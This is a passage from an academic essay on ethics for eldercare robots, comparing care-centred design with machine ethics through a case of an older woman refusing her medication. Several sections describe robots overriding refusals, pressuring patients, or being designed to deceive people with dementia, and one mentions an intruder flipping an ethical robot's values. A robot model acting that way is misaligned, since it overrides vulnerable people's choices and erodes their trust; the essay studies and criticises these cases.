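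| Responsiveness | She sees how the woman takes it | It records whether the tablet has gone | The woman can complain to her carer, who can have the robot changed |

A team that reached step 6 would probably recommend the robot that passes refusals on to a person. In variant A, it would take the cup away without arguing and leave a note for the carer, who could ask at noon about the woman's throat. In variant B, it would video call the nurse and try someone else if she did not answer. The team might also advise the family to keep the morning visit on some days.

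The robot would be an implicit ethical agent in Moor's sense. In variant B it would act much as EthEl does, but in variant A, unlike EthEl, it would give someone a chance to learn about the sore throat.

The verdict depends heavily on what care the robot is compared with. If nobody came at eight, and the woman had only a pillbox and a phone call from her daughter, the robot that handles refusals by itself might also be an improvement. It would at least remind her, and somebody might learn that she had stopped taking her medicine. But a family that cancelled the carer's visit to buy the robot could make it look better than it is by describing the pillbox and phone call as the "before". The team therefore has to establish what care she would get without the robot, including whether the visits would have ended anyway.

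*Designing robots with care*, a 2012 University of Twente account of van Wynsberghe's early work, used medication as an example. One limit it listed was that a robot could not talk to patients and convince them that they needed their drugs. Language models have removed much of that obstacle, and the Pepper robot can already rephrase its request to a reluctant user. Design teams now have to decide whether a robot should try to convince patients to take their medication.

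### What counts as a care practice

CCVSD applies only to robots used in a care practice. Van Wynsberghe counts a practice as care only if it responds to somebody's needs and the giver and receiver meet those needs through reciprocal interaction. A need is something a person cannot survive or be well without. People need water but only want beer, so a robot bartender falls outside the method.

The first condition is slightly puzzling in variant A, because a dose she can miss with little harm hardly seems to be a need. The team could reply that she needs the whole treatment, or help with the whole morning. Either reply seems reasonable, but the choice affects how much pressure on her seems justified, because a missed dose matters more if the need is for the whole treatment.

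The second condition asks for more than Tronto's responsiveness, because van Wynsberghe also requires the receiver to act with intention. Mopping a floor or picking a ripe cucumber is therefore not a care practice, since neither the floor nor the cucumber acts with intention. A dairy cow that walks up to a milking robot to relieve her swollen udder meets the condition.

Once a robot enters a practice, van Wynsberghe distinguishes four possible effects on reciprocity:

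- The robot leaves the interaction between two people as it was. A delivery robot in an office carries parcels, and staff still send their requests to the same colleague. The woman's robot would have this effect if it fetched water while her carer sat with her.
- It improves that interaction. Telepresence robots help people who are far apart to talk, and the video call to the nurse might do the same for the woman.
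- It impedes or ends it, as when a robot replaces a waiter, or the family cancels the carer's visit.
- It becomes a reciprocal partner itself.

Designers who start from scratch should aim for one of the first two effects. Van Wynsberghe called the last effect the most interesting and left it for future work. A robot with that effect would need enough artificial intelligence to recognise when a person's needs are changing and work out how to respond. This was speculation in 2016, but a robot that talks through a language model now comes much closer, at least in conversation.

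That possibility is hard to reconcile with her second condition. In a footnote disagreeing with Tronto, who thinks that technologies sometimes need care, van Wynsberghe writes that reciprocity requires intention from both giver and receiver, which technology cannot have. If so, no robot could be a reciprocal partner, however attentive its behaviour. If the giver only has to respond appropriately, as the milking robot example suggests, a good enough eldercare robot could qualify. She has since leaned towards the view that reciprocity requires intention, and has argued that designers should support reciprocity between people instead of faking it in a social robot.

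### Weighing returns

Van Wynsberghe writes that an ethical analysis starts from roles, relationships and responsibilities, but that consequences and duties then "must be weighed" to find the right thing to do. In variant B, the nurse weighs them after ruling out pain, explaining the risk and hearing the woman refuse again. The design team also has to weigh them, at an earlier stage. Passing on every refusal, as in variant A, makes it more likely that somebody notices a sore throat, but it also means that the woman cannot skip a tablet in private, and the team has to decide which matters more.

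Her dispute with the Andersons is therefore narrower than it first appears. In both approaches, people weigh autonomy against harm in advance, since the Andersons' ethicists judge the cases from which GenEth learns. The approaches differ when the robot meets a case that nobody has judged. The Andersons' robot applies its learned principle, while a robot like the one recommended above passes the case to a person. This difference matters in variant B, where the nurse can answer within minutes, but it would matter less if nobody could answer that quickly.

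The Andersons' readable clauses give their approach one advantage over CCVSD, which has no rule for weighing attentiveness against privacy. Two careful teams using CCVSD could study the same home and recommend different robots without either making a mistake. Pirni and colleagues call van Wynsberghe's approach non-principled and propose an alternative. Van Wynsberghe might reply that a rule would bring back the fixed scores that care ethicists object to, but she could still ask each team to publish what it weighed and why without weakening the method.

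### People who cannot reciprocate

Van Wynsberghe accepts that her second condition excludes infants and people in a coma. An infant may stop crying when fed, but she argues that this differs from a person knowingly telling a carer that they have had enough. She stresses that both groups still need and deserve care. The exclusion concerns only whether designers should use CCVSD to evaluate a robot that helps care for them.

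It does not fit the cow's case well, because she passes by walking to the machine, even though she does not knowingly tell anyone anything. By that standard, an infant who turns away from the bottle might pass too.

The woman with moderate dementia meets the condition on either reading, because she pushes the cup away and says no. In a few years she may no longer speak, and may only close her mouth or turn her head. If the condition requires her to tell the carer knowingly, the method would no longer cover a robot that feeds her, and its designers would lose the framework that makes them look for signs of refusal just when those signs are hardest to recognise. If purposeful movement is enough, the method would still apply. The second reading fits her case better, and it also fits Tronto's account, in which a carer learns from any response.

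Van Wynsberghe needs some condition that excludes floors, cucumbers and broken machines as care receivers. Requiring that the receiver can feel comfort or distress would do this, and would readmit infants and people with advanced dementia. It would not settle the case of a patient in a deep coma. A team could perhaps look at relations among the staff and family who care for that patient, but the patient could not tell the team whether it had got this right.

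### The nature-of-activities approach

Members of a team that follows CCVSD may still disagree about what a practice is for. To deal with this, *When Should We Use Care Robots?* (Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, 2015) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of action. People do a goal-directed activity, such as driving to work, for a result outside the activity. The point of a practice-oriented activity lies largely in doing it, as when someone runs a lap of a track and ends where she started.

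"When Should We Use Care Robots? The Nature-of-Activities Approach" argues that most care can be described either as a means to a goal or as a practice with value in itself. Lifting can be described as moving a patient from bed to wheelchair safely and at the right angle, or as an interaction in which the carer checks the patient's physical state, makes eye contact and earns trust. The paper treats both descriptions as legitimate and argues that disagreement between them may be impossible to resolve. It would therefore let older people decide how they want to be lifted, since someone who sees lifting as transport can reasonably prefer a machine, while someone who values the contact can reasonably refuse one.

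This gives the patient's own choice more weight than care ethics usually does, and Coeckelbergh would be less willing to defer to a preference for machines. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe limit their discussion to mentally competent people and accept that a nursing home, with its many staff and shared procedures, cannot always do what each resident prefers. They also warn that once institutions have bought robots, economic pressure may leave nobody free to choose a human carer, so governments and care providers would have to protect that option.

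Sometimes a design team can give the dangerous part of an activity to a robot and leave the rest to a nurse. Nurses on a children's cancer ward collect urine samples to test for toxins from chemotherapy. These toxins can pass through the skin, and nurses often have no time to put on protective clothing. Van Wynsberghe's proposed "wee-bot" would drive to the patient's room and wait for a nurse to confirm that she was there. It would then collect the sample from the toilet or waste bin and return to the nurse, who would decide whether to send it to the laboratory or have the robot analyse it. This design keeps the nurse present and accountable. *A method for integrating ethics into the design of robots*, van Wynsberghe's 2013 paper, uses the method in this way, from the start of the design process.

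Giving the woman her tablet can be divided in a similar way. Fetching it and pouring the water are goal-directed, and a robot can do both. Responding to a refusal is harder to classify. A carer may learn from the refusal that something is wrong, which would make the response practice-oriented and, on this approach, a job for a person. But the woman may regard the whole task as an errand and want the robot to accept her refusal. If somebody asked her on a good day, with her daughter there to help her think it over, her answer should count for a great deal in the design.

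The approach does not settle variant B. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe note that autonomy can conflict with life and health whether or not a robot is involved. Their example is a competent person who asks a lifting robot to drop her from a high balcony. They say a human helper would face the same limits, and they decline to take a position on the wider question. So the approach can help a team decide who should respond to the woman, but it has little to offer that responder once the woman has understood the danger and still says no.

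### How far people have used it

Researchers cite CCVSD far more often than they apply it. Van Wynsberghe's 2016 paper has 106 citations in Scopus, but Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care*, found that empirical researchers had made little practical use of the method. They suggest this is partly because designers struggle to predict how a robot will affect a care setting, and older people and carers who have never lived with one can't easily help them do so. Step 4, the description of the practice with the robot in it, is therefore largely guesswork until a prototype exists.

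Yuan and colleagues used Tronto's elements to review 18 studies of humanoid robots in residential aged care. The robots helped in some ways, but they were less attentive than human carers. They also gave carers extra work and could restrict carers' freedom to care well. The review shows that the elements are useful for finding faults, but it cannot show that teams who follow CCVSD build better robots, because the robots in the studies were designed by other methods.

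A year later, Vetter, Dobrosovestnova and colleagues (2024), in *From care practices to speculative vignettes*, wrote that they knew of no empirical study that had followed the method, and set out to apply it in Austria. They accompanied seven care workers on their shifts, interviewed six, and held three workshops that each paired a care worker with a resident. They made one important change to the method, letting participants say what good care meant to them instead of starting from Tronto's four elements. They built no robot, and ended with short fictional scenes about robots in a care home.

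In one scene, a robot announces that Mrs M's pain assessment is due. Mrs M hates talking about her arthritis, and the nurse, who had already noticed that her arthritis was worse, drops the assessment and suggests hand exercises. The robot's reminder is correct and on time, but it makes the nurse's job harder, which an engineer who looked only at whether assessments happened on time would miss.

The interviews also show that step 2 can turn up practices that are open to criticism. One care worker described a person with dementia who says that she does not want to eat, and recommended motivating her: "Try at least a spoon or two". Another care worker was happy when she had finished everything in the care plan. A robot designed to fit this practice smoothly would probably keep offering food. Van Wynsberghe intends the description to be open to criticism, so the design team could object. But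 people who refuse care had little chance to contribute criticism here, because only three of the ten participants were residents and the workshops were not designed for people with moderate or severe dementia.

The fullest application so far is Landuyt's (2026) thesis at Delft University of Technology, *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*. Working inside a robotics company, Landuyt interviewed 19 engineers and caregivers, developed software that steers a robot called TIAGo around people considerately, and then had 20 care receivers, caregivers and managers compare versions of the robot's behaviour.

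Engineers and caregivers on the project meant different things by the same care values, so Landuyt built a hierarchy that translates each value into technical constraints. The method also skips the engineering, which happens between describing a robot in step 3 and observing it in step 4. Landuyt filled this gap by having engineers record their technical trade-offs as ethical decisions. Some of these trade-offs are set as weights in the cost function, which the software uses to score possible movements. The thesis calls these weights the "magic numbers" of ethics. A team that keeps the robot from weighing duties in its moral decisions may therefore still use weights to set how closely the robot approaches someone who has just said no.

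People in different care settings judged the same robot behaviour differently. This supports van Wynsberghe's insistence on context, but it also makes the method laborious, because a judgement from one care home may not hold in the next. The engineers told Landuyt that the tools helped them structure what they already partly knew. The project concerned how a robot moves and did not test what it should do when someone refuses care.

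Liedo, Van Grunsven and Marin (2024), in *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices*, try to widen the method, which they argue covers the patient's feelings in detail but too little of what paid carers go through. They draw on the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's idea of emotional labour, the work of managing one's own feelings to produce the right feeling in somebody else. Many care workers find this the most rewarding part of the job, which makes it easy for employers to leave it unpaid and unrecognised. Liedo and colleagues trace the gap partly to van Wynsberghe's use of Tronto's four original phases of care without the fifth, caring with, which concerns how a society shares out the work of care.

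Their point applies to the robot that passes refusals on. It would do the fetching, which takes little emotional effort, and leave people to handle the mornings when the woman is frightened or angry. The nurse might spend her shift on video calls with one upset patient after another, and the carer who arrives at noon might be given less time than before because the robot was supposed to save some. A design team could record this in step 5 and recommend longer visits in step 6, but the agency that employs the carer would decide whether to pay for them.

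## Do care robots need to make moral decisions?

The robot that a CCVSD team would probably recommend brings the tablet and passes each refusal to a person, so it never has to judge whether a refusal should stand. If that works, machine ethicists need to explain why anyone should build a robot that makes such judgements itself. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) ask the whole field for this explanation. They go through the reasons machine ethicists have given for building artificial moral agents, reject each one, and conclude that the burden of proof lies with the builders, without claiming that such agents are impossible. Until somebody meets that burden, they want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, while academics continue to study the subject.

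Neither side has much evidence, so it matters who has the burden of proof. If the builders have it, the robots stay off the market when the evidence is evenly balanced. That seems fair in eldercare, since the people who would live with these robots are often in a poor position to complain about them.

### A moral situation and a moral role

Some machine ethicists think artificial moral agents are inevitable because robots will enter hospitals, homes and battlefields and meet moral problems there. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins agree that robots will enter these places, but not that this makes artificial moral agents inevitable. A therapy dog in a care home also works among frail people whom it could hurt, and its trainers make it safe and reliable without expecting it to reason about ethics. Corti, a machine that advises on heart attacks, is used in life-or-death situations, but a human operator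 decides what to do. A machine without a moral role, such as a hospital microwave, doesn't need moral reasoning. Giving a machine a moral role is a choice, so artificial moral agents are not inevitable.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also object that their opponents define moral situations too loosely. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz wrote that any ordinary situation can become a moral one if a robot's action or inaction could harm someone. They reply that devices connected to the internet can harm people by leaking their data, so by this standard even a smart kettle would need ethical reasoning.

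A therapy dog normally has a handler beside it, and Corti has an operator on the line whenever it is working, but at eight in the morning the woman is alone with the robot. It may therefore end up with a moral role that nobody chose to give it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins do not consider this possibility.

### Harm, complexity, trust and better reasoning

Machine ethicists also argue that moral reasoning would stop robots from harming people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that engineers already prevent harm by adding safety features or restricting where people use a machine. Lift doors have sensors, lawnmowers have guards, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. If "moral" only means "safe", they would rather call the robot safe, because "moral" encourages users to believe that it may care about them. A sensor that stops the robot's arm when the woman pushes the cup away is one such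 safety feature. But a missed dose can harm her even if the robot does nothing dangerous.

Another argument is that designers cannot predict everything a sophisticated robot will do, so it needs moral competence to govern its own behaviour in new situations. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would restrict the situations instead. Nobody can predict AlphaGo's next move, but this causes no moral problem because the program only plays the board game Go. Robbins later called a stronger version of this idea envelopment. A dishwasher is enveloped because it works inside a box, whereas a humanoid robot washing up at the sink might hit somebody. Designers cannot put the woman's robot in a box, because its job is to approach her, but they can limit it to bringing the tablet, asking twice and calling a person.

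Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that if the public is supposed to trust a robot's designers or development process, codes of conduct and certification would help more than moral reasoning inside the machine. They also think it is inconsistent to promote artificial moral agents both because robots are unpredictable and because people will trust them. The Andersons can fairly reply that people can read their principle. But a fixed rule would be even easier for the woman to understand, since the robot could tell her, "If you say no twice, I will let your nurse know."

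Some machine ethicists expect machines to reason better than people, because machines never tire and have no favourites. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that this assumes a known standard of moral truth, that emotions may be necessary for moral judgement, and that people who hand moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them. The first objection would also rule out nurses' decisions about refusals, which they make every day without a known standard. Doubts about machines' consistency have more force now that robots talk through language models. MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2024 study that tested 20 models on 1,730 dilemmas in which either choice was defensible. Even the most advanced models gave consistent answers only 60% to 80% of the time when the wording of a dilemma changed. Newer models may do better, but a robot with this weakness might respond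 differently to "no, thank you" and "take that away". A principle like the Andersons' would treat the two refusals alike if their scores were the same.

### Where care ethics comes in

Although van Wynsberghe works in care ethics, none of these arguments depends on it. Someone who thinks morality consists of maximising welfare could accept every step, and the arguments apply to cars and weapons as much as to eldercare. A machine ethicist who refuted care ethics would still have to answer van Wynsberghe and Robbins's arguments.

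The two critiques support each other in places. Care ethicists also doubt that impartiality is always a strength, since a daughter's attachment to her mother helps her see what is wrong. The worry about lost skills fits Coeckelbergh's view that caring is a craft, because a carer who never meets a refusal gets no practice at responding to one. A CCVSD team also asks who has the moral role when it records each person's responsibilities.

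But the care critique sets a higher standard. Suppose that in variant A the robot brings the tablet, accepts the refusal and records it in a file that nobody reads, so nobody finds out about the sore throat. The robot is safe and predictable, and no one claims that it can reason morally, so Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's 2018 argument gives no reason to object to it.

### The shortage of carers

Eight authors answered van Wynsberghe and Robbins in the joint paper by Poulsen and colleagues. They replied separately because they disagree about whether anyone should use artificial moral agents, though all of them think research on such machines is worthwhile.

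Because too few people are available to do care work, Susan and Michael Anderson think it is ethically better to build machines that can do it than to leave it undone, as long as the machines behave ethically. For example, a robot could help someone who wants to stay at home when no trained person is free. Poulsen goes further and expects the shortage to make artificial moral agents necessary in healthcare. However, he would not want one performing surgery, because an ethical decision that interrupted the operation could injure the patient.

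A shortage of carers is a good reason to build robots that fetch and remind, but it is a reason to build robots that judge refusals only if there are too few people even to answer the robots' calls. Suppose one nurse covers 200 homes, one person in ten refuses a tablet on a given morning, and each call takes ten minutes. The nurse would have 20 calls, or more than three hours' work, and many of the calls would come at around eight o'clock. If only a fifth of the refusals concern a critical medicine, the robots could call about those four and leave notes for the carers about the rest. So the shortage requires somebody to set priorities, but the nurse can do this in advance by marking the critical medicines.

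Care ethicists who follow Tronto would also question why the shortage exists, since a society decides how much it pays carers and how it divides their work. Robots that make a shortage bearable may prolong it. That is a serious objection to the policy, but it does not help a woman whose agency has no carer to send tomorrow morning, and the Andersons' argument still counts in her case.

The Andersons would still keep humans in the loop on disputed questions, and they would blame a robot's designers and builders for its unethical behaviour. They also say a home robot would mostly face small conflicts, such as whether to remind somebody now or charge its battery first.

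### Automating a task that has a moral side

Fabio Fossa, who also contributed to the joint paper, gives the best answer to the distinction between a moral situation and a moral role. He argues that the moral role comes with the task, so people do not choose separately whether to give it to an autonomous machine. If a task calls for moral judgement when a person does it, handing the whole task to an autonomous machine gives the machine a moral role too. Corti has no moral role because people still run the emergency service. If a company automated the entire service, including the operators' work, it would give the system a moral role.

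Fossa sees three options for such a task. People can forbid automating it, ignore its moral side, or design the machine to deal with that side. He also considers a machine that freezes whenever it meets a moral question, but thinks few people would want one. For self-driving cars, he prefers designing the machine to deal with the moral side.

He illustrates the difference between safety and morality with a robot of the distant future that feeds a patient whose illness has left her weak but has not affected her judgement. When she decides to stop eating, the robot continues to feed her. It does not hurt her physically, so it is safe, but it arguably wrongs her by overriding her refusal. A designer who had thought only about safety might never notice the problem.

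Giving someone a tablet includes responding if they refuse it. If the woman's robot does the whole task while she is alone, it has a moral role whatever its designers intend, because whatever it does after she refuses, even nothing, determines how her refusal is handled for the next few minutes or hours. The designers can still avoid leaving the moral judgement to the robot. The family could keep the carer's visit, which corresponds to forbidding the automation, or the nurse and the designers could write a rule for refusals, which would also count as designing for the moral side.

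Stopping also works better in her home than on a road. A car that stops in the middle of a junction endangers people, but a robot can sensibly stop offering the cup and call a nurse. Fossa's argument therefore shows that somebody must decide how the robot handles refusals, but not that the robot must reason about them.

The woman may also see the robot as a moral agent. *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) drew on 36 studies and found that human-like behaviour is one of the factors that encourage people to see a machine this way. Few of the studies measured this perception directly, so the review also relied on signs such as whether people blamed the machine. A robot that follows the nurse's rule in a warm, disappointed voice might make the woman feel judged. Designers can reduce that risk by having the robot say plainly that it is passing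 on a message for the nurse. This would also meet part of Coeckelbergh's objection to machines that appear to take over care.

### Fixed rules or a principle

Alejandro Rosas, a philosopher who also contributed to the joint paper, thinks that machines with knowledge of every domain will one day need to reason morally, but he does not think today's care robots do. A patient's needs, including what she asks for, are facts, and a robot can respond to them as an implicit ethical agent, following rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x".

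An ethicist could write every rule in advance for a program as small as MedEthEx. It covers 18 possible cases, and a robot that looked up the 18 answers would act exactly as it would under the learned rule. The value-driven robot has ten yes-or-no perceptions, which allow 1,024 combinations. Many of these cannot occur, but few people would want to answer the rest by hand. If its designers also let it detect a wince, fear and cold, as a care ethicist might ask, the number rises to 8,192. Each added perception makes it harder to write every rule in advance and strengthens the case for giving the robot a general principle. Anyone who distrusts the principle can have the robot call a person when it meets a combination that nobody has judged.

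Rosas makes an exception for a robot that has to make a patient feel cared for in a sense close to love or friendship. Such a robot would have to mimic emotions and fit them to many situations, and might need moral reasoning to reconcile the patient's health with her feelings. He does not consider the mimicry deceptive as long as the robot really follows ethical principles. The Andersons disagree, because they think it is wrong to deliberately fool vulnerable people into believing that a robot has feelings for them. Most care ethicists would probably agree with the Andersons, because a person who responds to feigned concern has misunderstood the relationship.

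Alan Winfield, a roboticist who has built simple ethical robots, agrees with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable. He points out that only a few laboratory prototypes existed in 2019, so a call to stop commercial development was premature. He treats the robots as scientific models of moral behaviour and doubts that it is wise to use them in the world. If they ever became practical, he would want public consultation first and stricter oversight than for ordinary robots.

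He is also cautious for an engineering reason. He and a colleague found that they could make an ethical robot competitive or aggressive by changing less than one line of its code. A compact principle that an overseer can easily read is also easy for an intruder to change. If an intruder reversed the score for autonomy, the robot in the woman's home could press hardest on the refusals it should respect most. An intruder could change a fixed rule too, but would do less harm with a robot that can only ask, record and call.

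Rosas and Winfield do not try to answer the care critique, but the views of both are compatible with it. If present care robots do not need to reason morally, people have to do that reasoning, and care ethicists can advise them on it.

### The defence by Formosa and Ryan

The fullest later defence of artificial moral agents came in 2021 from Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*. They agree that a toaster needs only to be safe, and they object to blanket arguments for or against moral machines. In their view a robot may need to make moral judgements in three kinds of case:

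- Somebody will come to harm if the robot does nothing, as when a person falls into a river.
- The robot must choose between the safety of different people, as a robot that allocates scarce medical attention would.
- Safety conflicts with another value, and their example is a patient who refuses medicine.

In each case they add the condition that handing the judgement to a human is impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate.

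Formosa and Ryan argue that a robot designed only for safety might ignore a patient's autonomy by trying to make sure she always takes her medicine. They conclude that the task needs a robot such as EthEl. This is a good argument against designing for safety alone. But a nurse's rule that lets the patient skip any medicine not marked critical also respects her autonomy, and a robot can follow it without weighing her autonomy against harm. Formosa and Ryan describe implicit ethical agents as machines that deal only with safety and reliability, so they do not consider an implicit agent designed to respect refusals.

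In eldercare, the condition that matters most is that the robot cannot hand the decision to a person. Variant B does not meet it, because the nurse can answer within minutes. A storm that kept the carer away and cut off the video link all day would meet it. Even then, a rule could cover much of the day, for example by having the robot ask the woman about the dose once an hour and sound an alarm by two o'clock. But if she began to cry each time it asked, the robot would have to continue or stop, and the rule might not cover that choice. Unless its designers had set a default, the robot would need some way to weigh her distress against the missed dose. Formosa and Ryan's argument has force in such cases, although they are rare. People also partly control how often they occur, since an agency makes a handover impossible when it chooses not to staff its phone line.

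Formosa and Ryan are more cautious about care robots than about self-driving cars, which have no time to consult anyone in an emergency. They accept that carebots could harm carers' moral skills, and that people could use the robots to justify neglecting isolated older people. They also note that designers might give a robot moral reasons to deceive a person with dementia into taking her medicine, which would make it less trustworthy.

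### The fourth glass of wine

In one of van Wynsberghe and Robbins's examples, an older person at home asks a robot to fetch a fourth glass of wine. Bringing it may contribute to poor health, and refusing restricts the person's choice. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that anyone can say clearly which robot is the good one. Several machine ethicists responded to this challenge, including the philosopher Erica Neely, a co-author of the joint paper.

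| Respondent | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| The Andersons | Weigh autonomy against harm. If her doctor has asked to hear about heavy drinking, contact the doctor and do not bring the wine. |
| Poulsen | Put her wellbeing before her pleasure. |
| Neely | Probably refuse if its job is to look after her health, and bring the wine if it is only an extra pair of hands. In palliative care, bringing it would probably be right. |
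| Formosa and Ryan | Usually bring it, depending on matters such as how drunk she is. |

These authors have somewhat different cases in mind, so their answers do not quite contradict each other, but they lean in different directions on an everyday request. If machines must stay out of disputed cases, as the Andersons propose, a robot at home often could not act by itself.

Neely refuses because, she argues, a person who accepts a health robot has agreed in advance to some paternalism. This is a weak basis for ignoring the woman with the tablet, because her family bought the robot and she may not have understood what it would do. Neely acknowledges that her argument is limited, since patients may refuse or withdraw from treatment, and she concludes that a care robot may need moral reasoning because the considerations are so varied. Care ethicists agree that the considerations are varied, but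 conclude that somebody should go and see the person.

### Emotions and the right reasons

The Andersons do not want ethical robots to have emotions. They say people get carried away by their feelings and act badly, so it is better to follow a principle. But they insist that a robot must recognise the feelings of the people it deals with and respond properly.

A robot that could recognise a wince and call the nurse would do much of what a carer's sympathy achieves when a woman has a sore throat, which answers part of the care critique. But designers would have to know which feelings to make it recognise, whereas sympathy also leads carers to wonder about things nobody told them to look for, such as why a lonely woman refuses her tablet every morning. Neely observes that the main ethical theories do not require a moral agent to feel anything, but she names the ethics of care as an exception,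 so her reply does not answer the care critique.

Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that a machine without feelings cannot be a moral agent. A moral zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves just as people do but feels nothing. Suppose a robot sees somebody struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. A person would treat the other's aching arms as a reason to help, but Véliz says they only trigger an instruction in the robot, because it has no idea what aching arms feel like and does not want to relieve them. She argues that a being must have feelings to value anything, and must value something to act for moral reasons. If she is right, Moor's explicit ethical agents cannot exist unless they are also full ethical agents.

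The Andersons can accept much of this. They never claimed that their robot was morally responsible, and they distinguish between doing the right action and deserving praise or blame for it. The woman first needs somebody to attend to her throat, and a robot that feels nothing could still call a nurse. Véliz's argument matters more for accountability. She and the Andersons agree that if the robot cannot answer for what it did, a person has to.

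Care ethicists disagree about whether a robot can take part in care. A follower of Noddings would say that a robot without feelings could not care at all, but a follower of Tronto could let a robot do part of the work as long as someone who can value the person being cared for remains responsible for it.

In 2007 the Andersons set virtue ethics aside for a similar reason. They were concerned only with what machines do, and virtue ethics asks what sort of person to be rather than what to do. That is a reasonable way to exclude a theory about character alone, but it would not exclude Tronto's elements, which also describe how people carry out an act. Anyone who designs a robot has to decide how it carries out its acts.

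Virtue ethics has since returned to machine ethics, although the Andersons had thought it unsuitable for machines. Gibea and Uszkai (2026), in *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, want self-driving cars to have a "functional" form of phronesis, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom. Such a car would draw on experience to make decisions that suit the situation. They focus more on everyday coordination, such as letting another driver merge, than on whom a car should hit in a crash. The idea is attractive for care because responding to a refused tablet is more like handling a merge than a crash. But drivers share signals, such as flashing their headlights to let somebody in, and they find out within seconds whether a merge worked. The woman may have signals that only her daughter understands, and people may not know for weeks whether the robot judged her refusal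 well.

### Moral judgement on a large scale

Herzog (2021), in *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, supports research but warns against early commercial use. He finds two of van Wynsberghe and Robbins's rebuttals unsatisfactory, those about better moral reasoning and a better understanding of morality. He argues that doubts about whether moral truths exist do not show that people will learn nothing by trying to build moral machines. He worries that businesses will adopt whatever lets them make moral decisions faster. He imagines a chief executive who buys software assistants that copy the executive's moral views and uses them to manage several parts of the business. Human managers sometimes resist instructions they think are wrong, but the copies would not.

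In eldercare, the equivalent would be a home-care agency whose director sets the rule for handling refusals in 300 homes. A human carer who thinks the agency reports too much may not report a skipped vitamin, and another may stay late because something seems wrong. Robots that follow the director's rule would do neither. This uniformity would have advantages, since the response to a refusal would not depend on which carer came that day, but the fixed rules that van Wynsberghe and Robbins prefer would have the same advantages. If the director set the threshold badly, the robots would repeat the mistake in all 300 homes, and on many mornings no carer would be there to notice.

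## Can attentive care be built into a machine?

Some researchers accept the care ethics criticism that a fixed rule treats different people alike, and they try to address it in the robot's design. Their robots would learn what each person values, follow principles drawn from care ethics, or monitor faces and voices for signs of distress.

### Choices made while the robot runs

Poulsen and Burmeister (2019), in *Overcoming carer shortages with care robots*, detail Poulsen's proposal that a robot should fit its care to each patient. They use van Wynsberghe's method to study a care practice, but object that the method leaves designers to decide which of a person's values should give way. Their alternative, Values in Motion Design, postpones some of those decisions until the robot is running.

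Intrinsic values, such as safety and wellbeing, are the ends of care. Designers fix these in advance, along with limits such as how fast a robot's arm may move. Extrinsic values concern how a person wants a carer to treat her on the way to those ends. When someone needs a bath, hygiene is intrinsic, while independence and quiet are extrinsic. The robot would handle the extrinsic values as follows:

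1. It lists the values that matter to this person and sorts them into five grades, from most to least valued.
2. When a choice arises, it considers the highest-graded values first and picks an action that suits them and still serves the fixed end.
3. It keeps the list up to date by asking her or her guardian, listening to what they volunteer, conferring with other carers and checking its own interpretation.

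In his section of a joint reply with colleagues, Poulsen says a robot has "limited moral freedom" if it makes ethical decisions only in situations that people have specified beforehand.

In one of the scenarios, a robot delivers medicine in a nursing home. It has no information that a resident has overslept and is getting out of bed half dressed. If he values privacy most, the robot knocks. If he values independence most, it also knocks, instead of calling a human carer. If he values company most, and privacy and dignity much less, it lets itself in and reminds him about his medicine.

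This robot uses a ranking instead of scores for harm and autonomy, but a ranking leaves out how much is at stake in a particular moment. For example, a man who loves unexpected visitors may still not want one while he is getting dressed.

The method also leaves little room for refusal. Poulsen and Burmeister designed each scenario so that the fixed end was met whichever value ranked highest. The woman's values could therefore change how the robot brings her tablet, but not whether she takes it, much as the resident in the bathing video could influence only how staff washed her. Designers could leave more room for refusal by fixing wellbeing as the end, since skipping the tablet in variant A hardly affects her wellbeing. But in variant B the robot would then have to judge how much wellbeing she may give up for her independence, a judgment the method was supposed to keep the robot from making.

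Consent is one of the values the robot can rank, and for one imagined patient it is in the second-lowest grade. Many people do not want a carer to ask about every small thing, but a robot that ranked consent low would have a reason to discount refusals that could show it had made a mistake.

### What 102 people thought of it

Poulsen and Burmeister tested the idea in 2017 with written descriptions, because no such robot existed. They first consulted a registered nurse, a robotics academic, a computer ethicist and a computer scientist. Three of the four thought the robot would deliver good, customised care, but all four objected to it offering comfort.

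The original design also allowed the robot to persuade people to take their medicine, even by bringing it to the patient's mouth. The computer ethicist suggested that the robot could stand in front of the television instead. The nurse responded to such ideas by citing her own profession's rules, which forbid threats, intimidation, misdirection and lying. The robotics academic wanted the robot to call for help, because the patient might already have taken the dose. Poulsen and Burmeister removed the persuasion before showing the scenarios to the public, so the survey provides little evidence of how people would want a robot to respond when they say no.

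Of the 102 people who began the online survey, 50 finished it. They read two scenarios in three versions, each with a different top value. After each version, they said whether the robot had respected how they wanted to be treated and whether they would trust its decision.

| Scenario | Top value | Felt respected (of 50) | Trusted the decision (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomy | 45 | 40 |
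| 1 | Respect | 40 | 30 |
| 1 | Dignity | 20 | 35 |
| 2 | Privacy | 45 | 48 |
| 2 | Independence | 41 | 39 |
| 2 | Social connectedness | 38 | 37 |

On average, 38 of the 50 answered yes to each question, and 66% said they were likely or very likely to use such a robot. Poulsen and Burmeister conclude that their framework can determine good care while the robot runs. The survey supports less than that, because respondents learned what the person valued most before they saw a robot act on it. Their approval suggests that the robot's actions fitted those values, but not that a robot could discover what a person values. The dignity version is a useful warning, since many more people trusted the robot's decision than felt respected by it.

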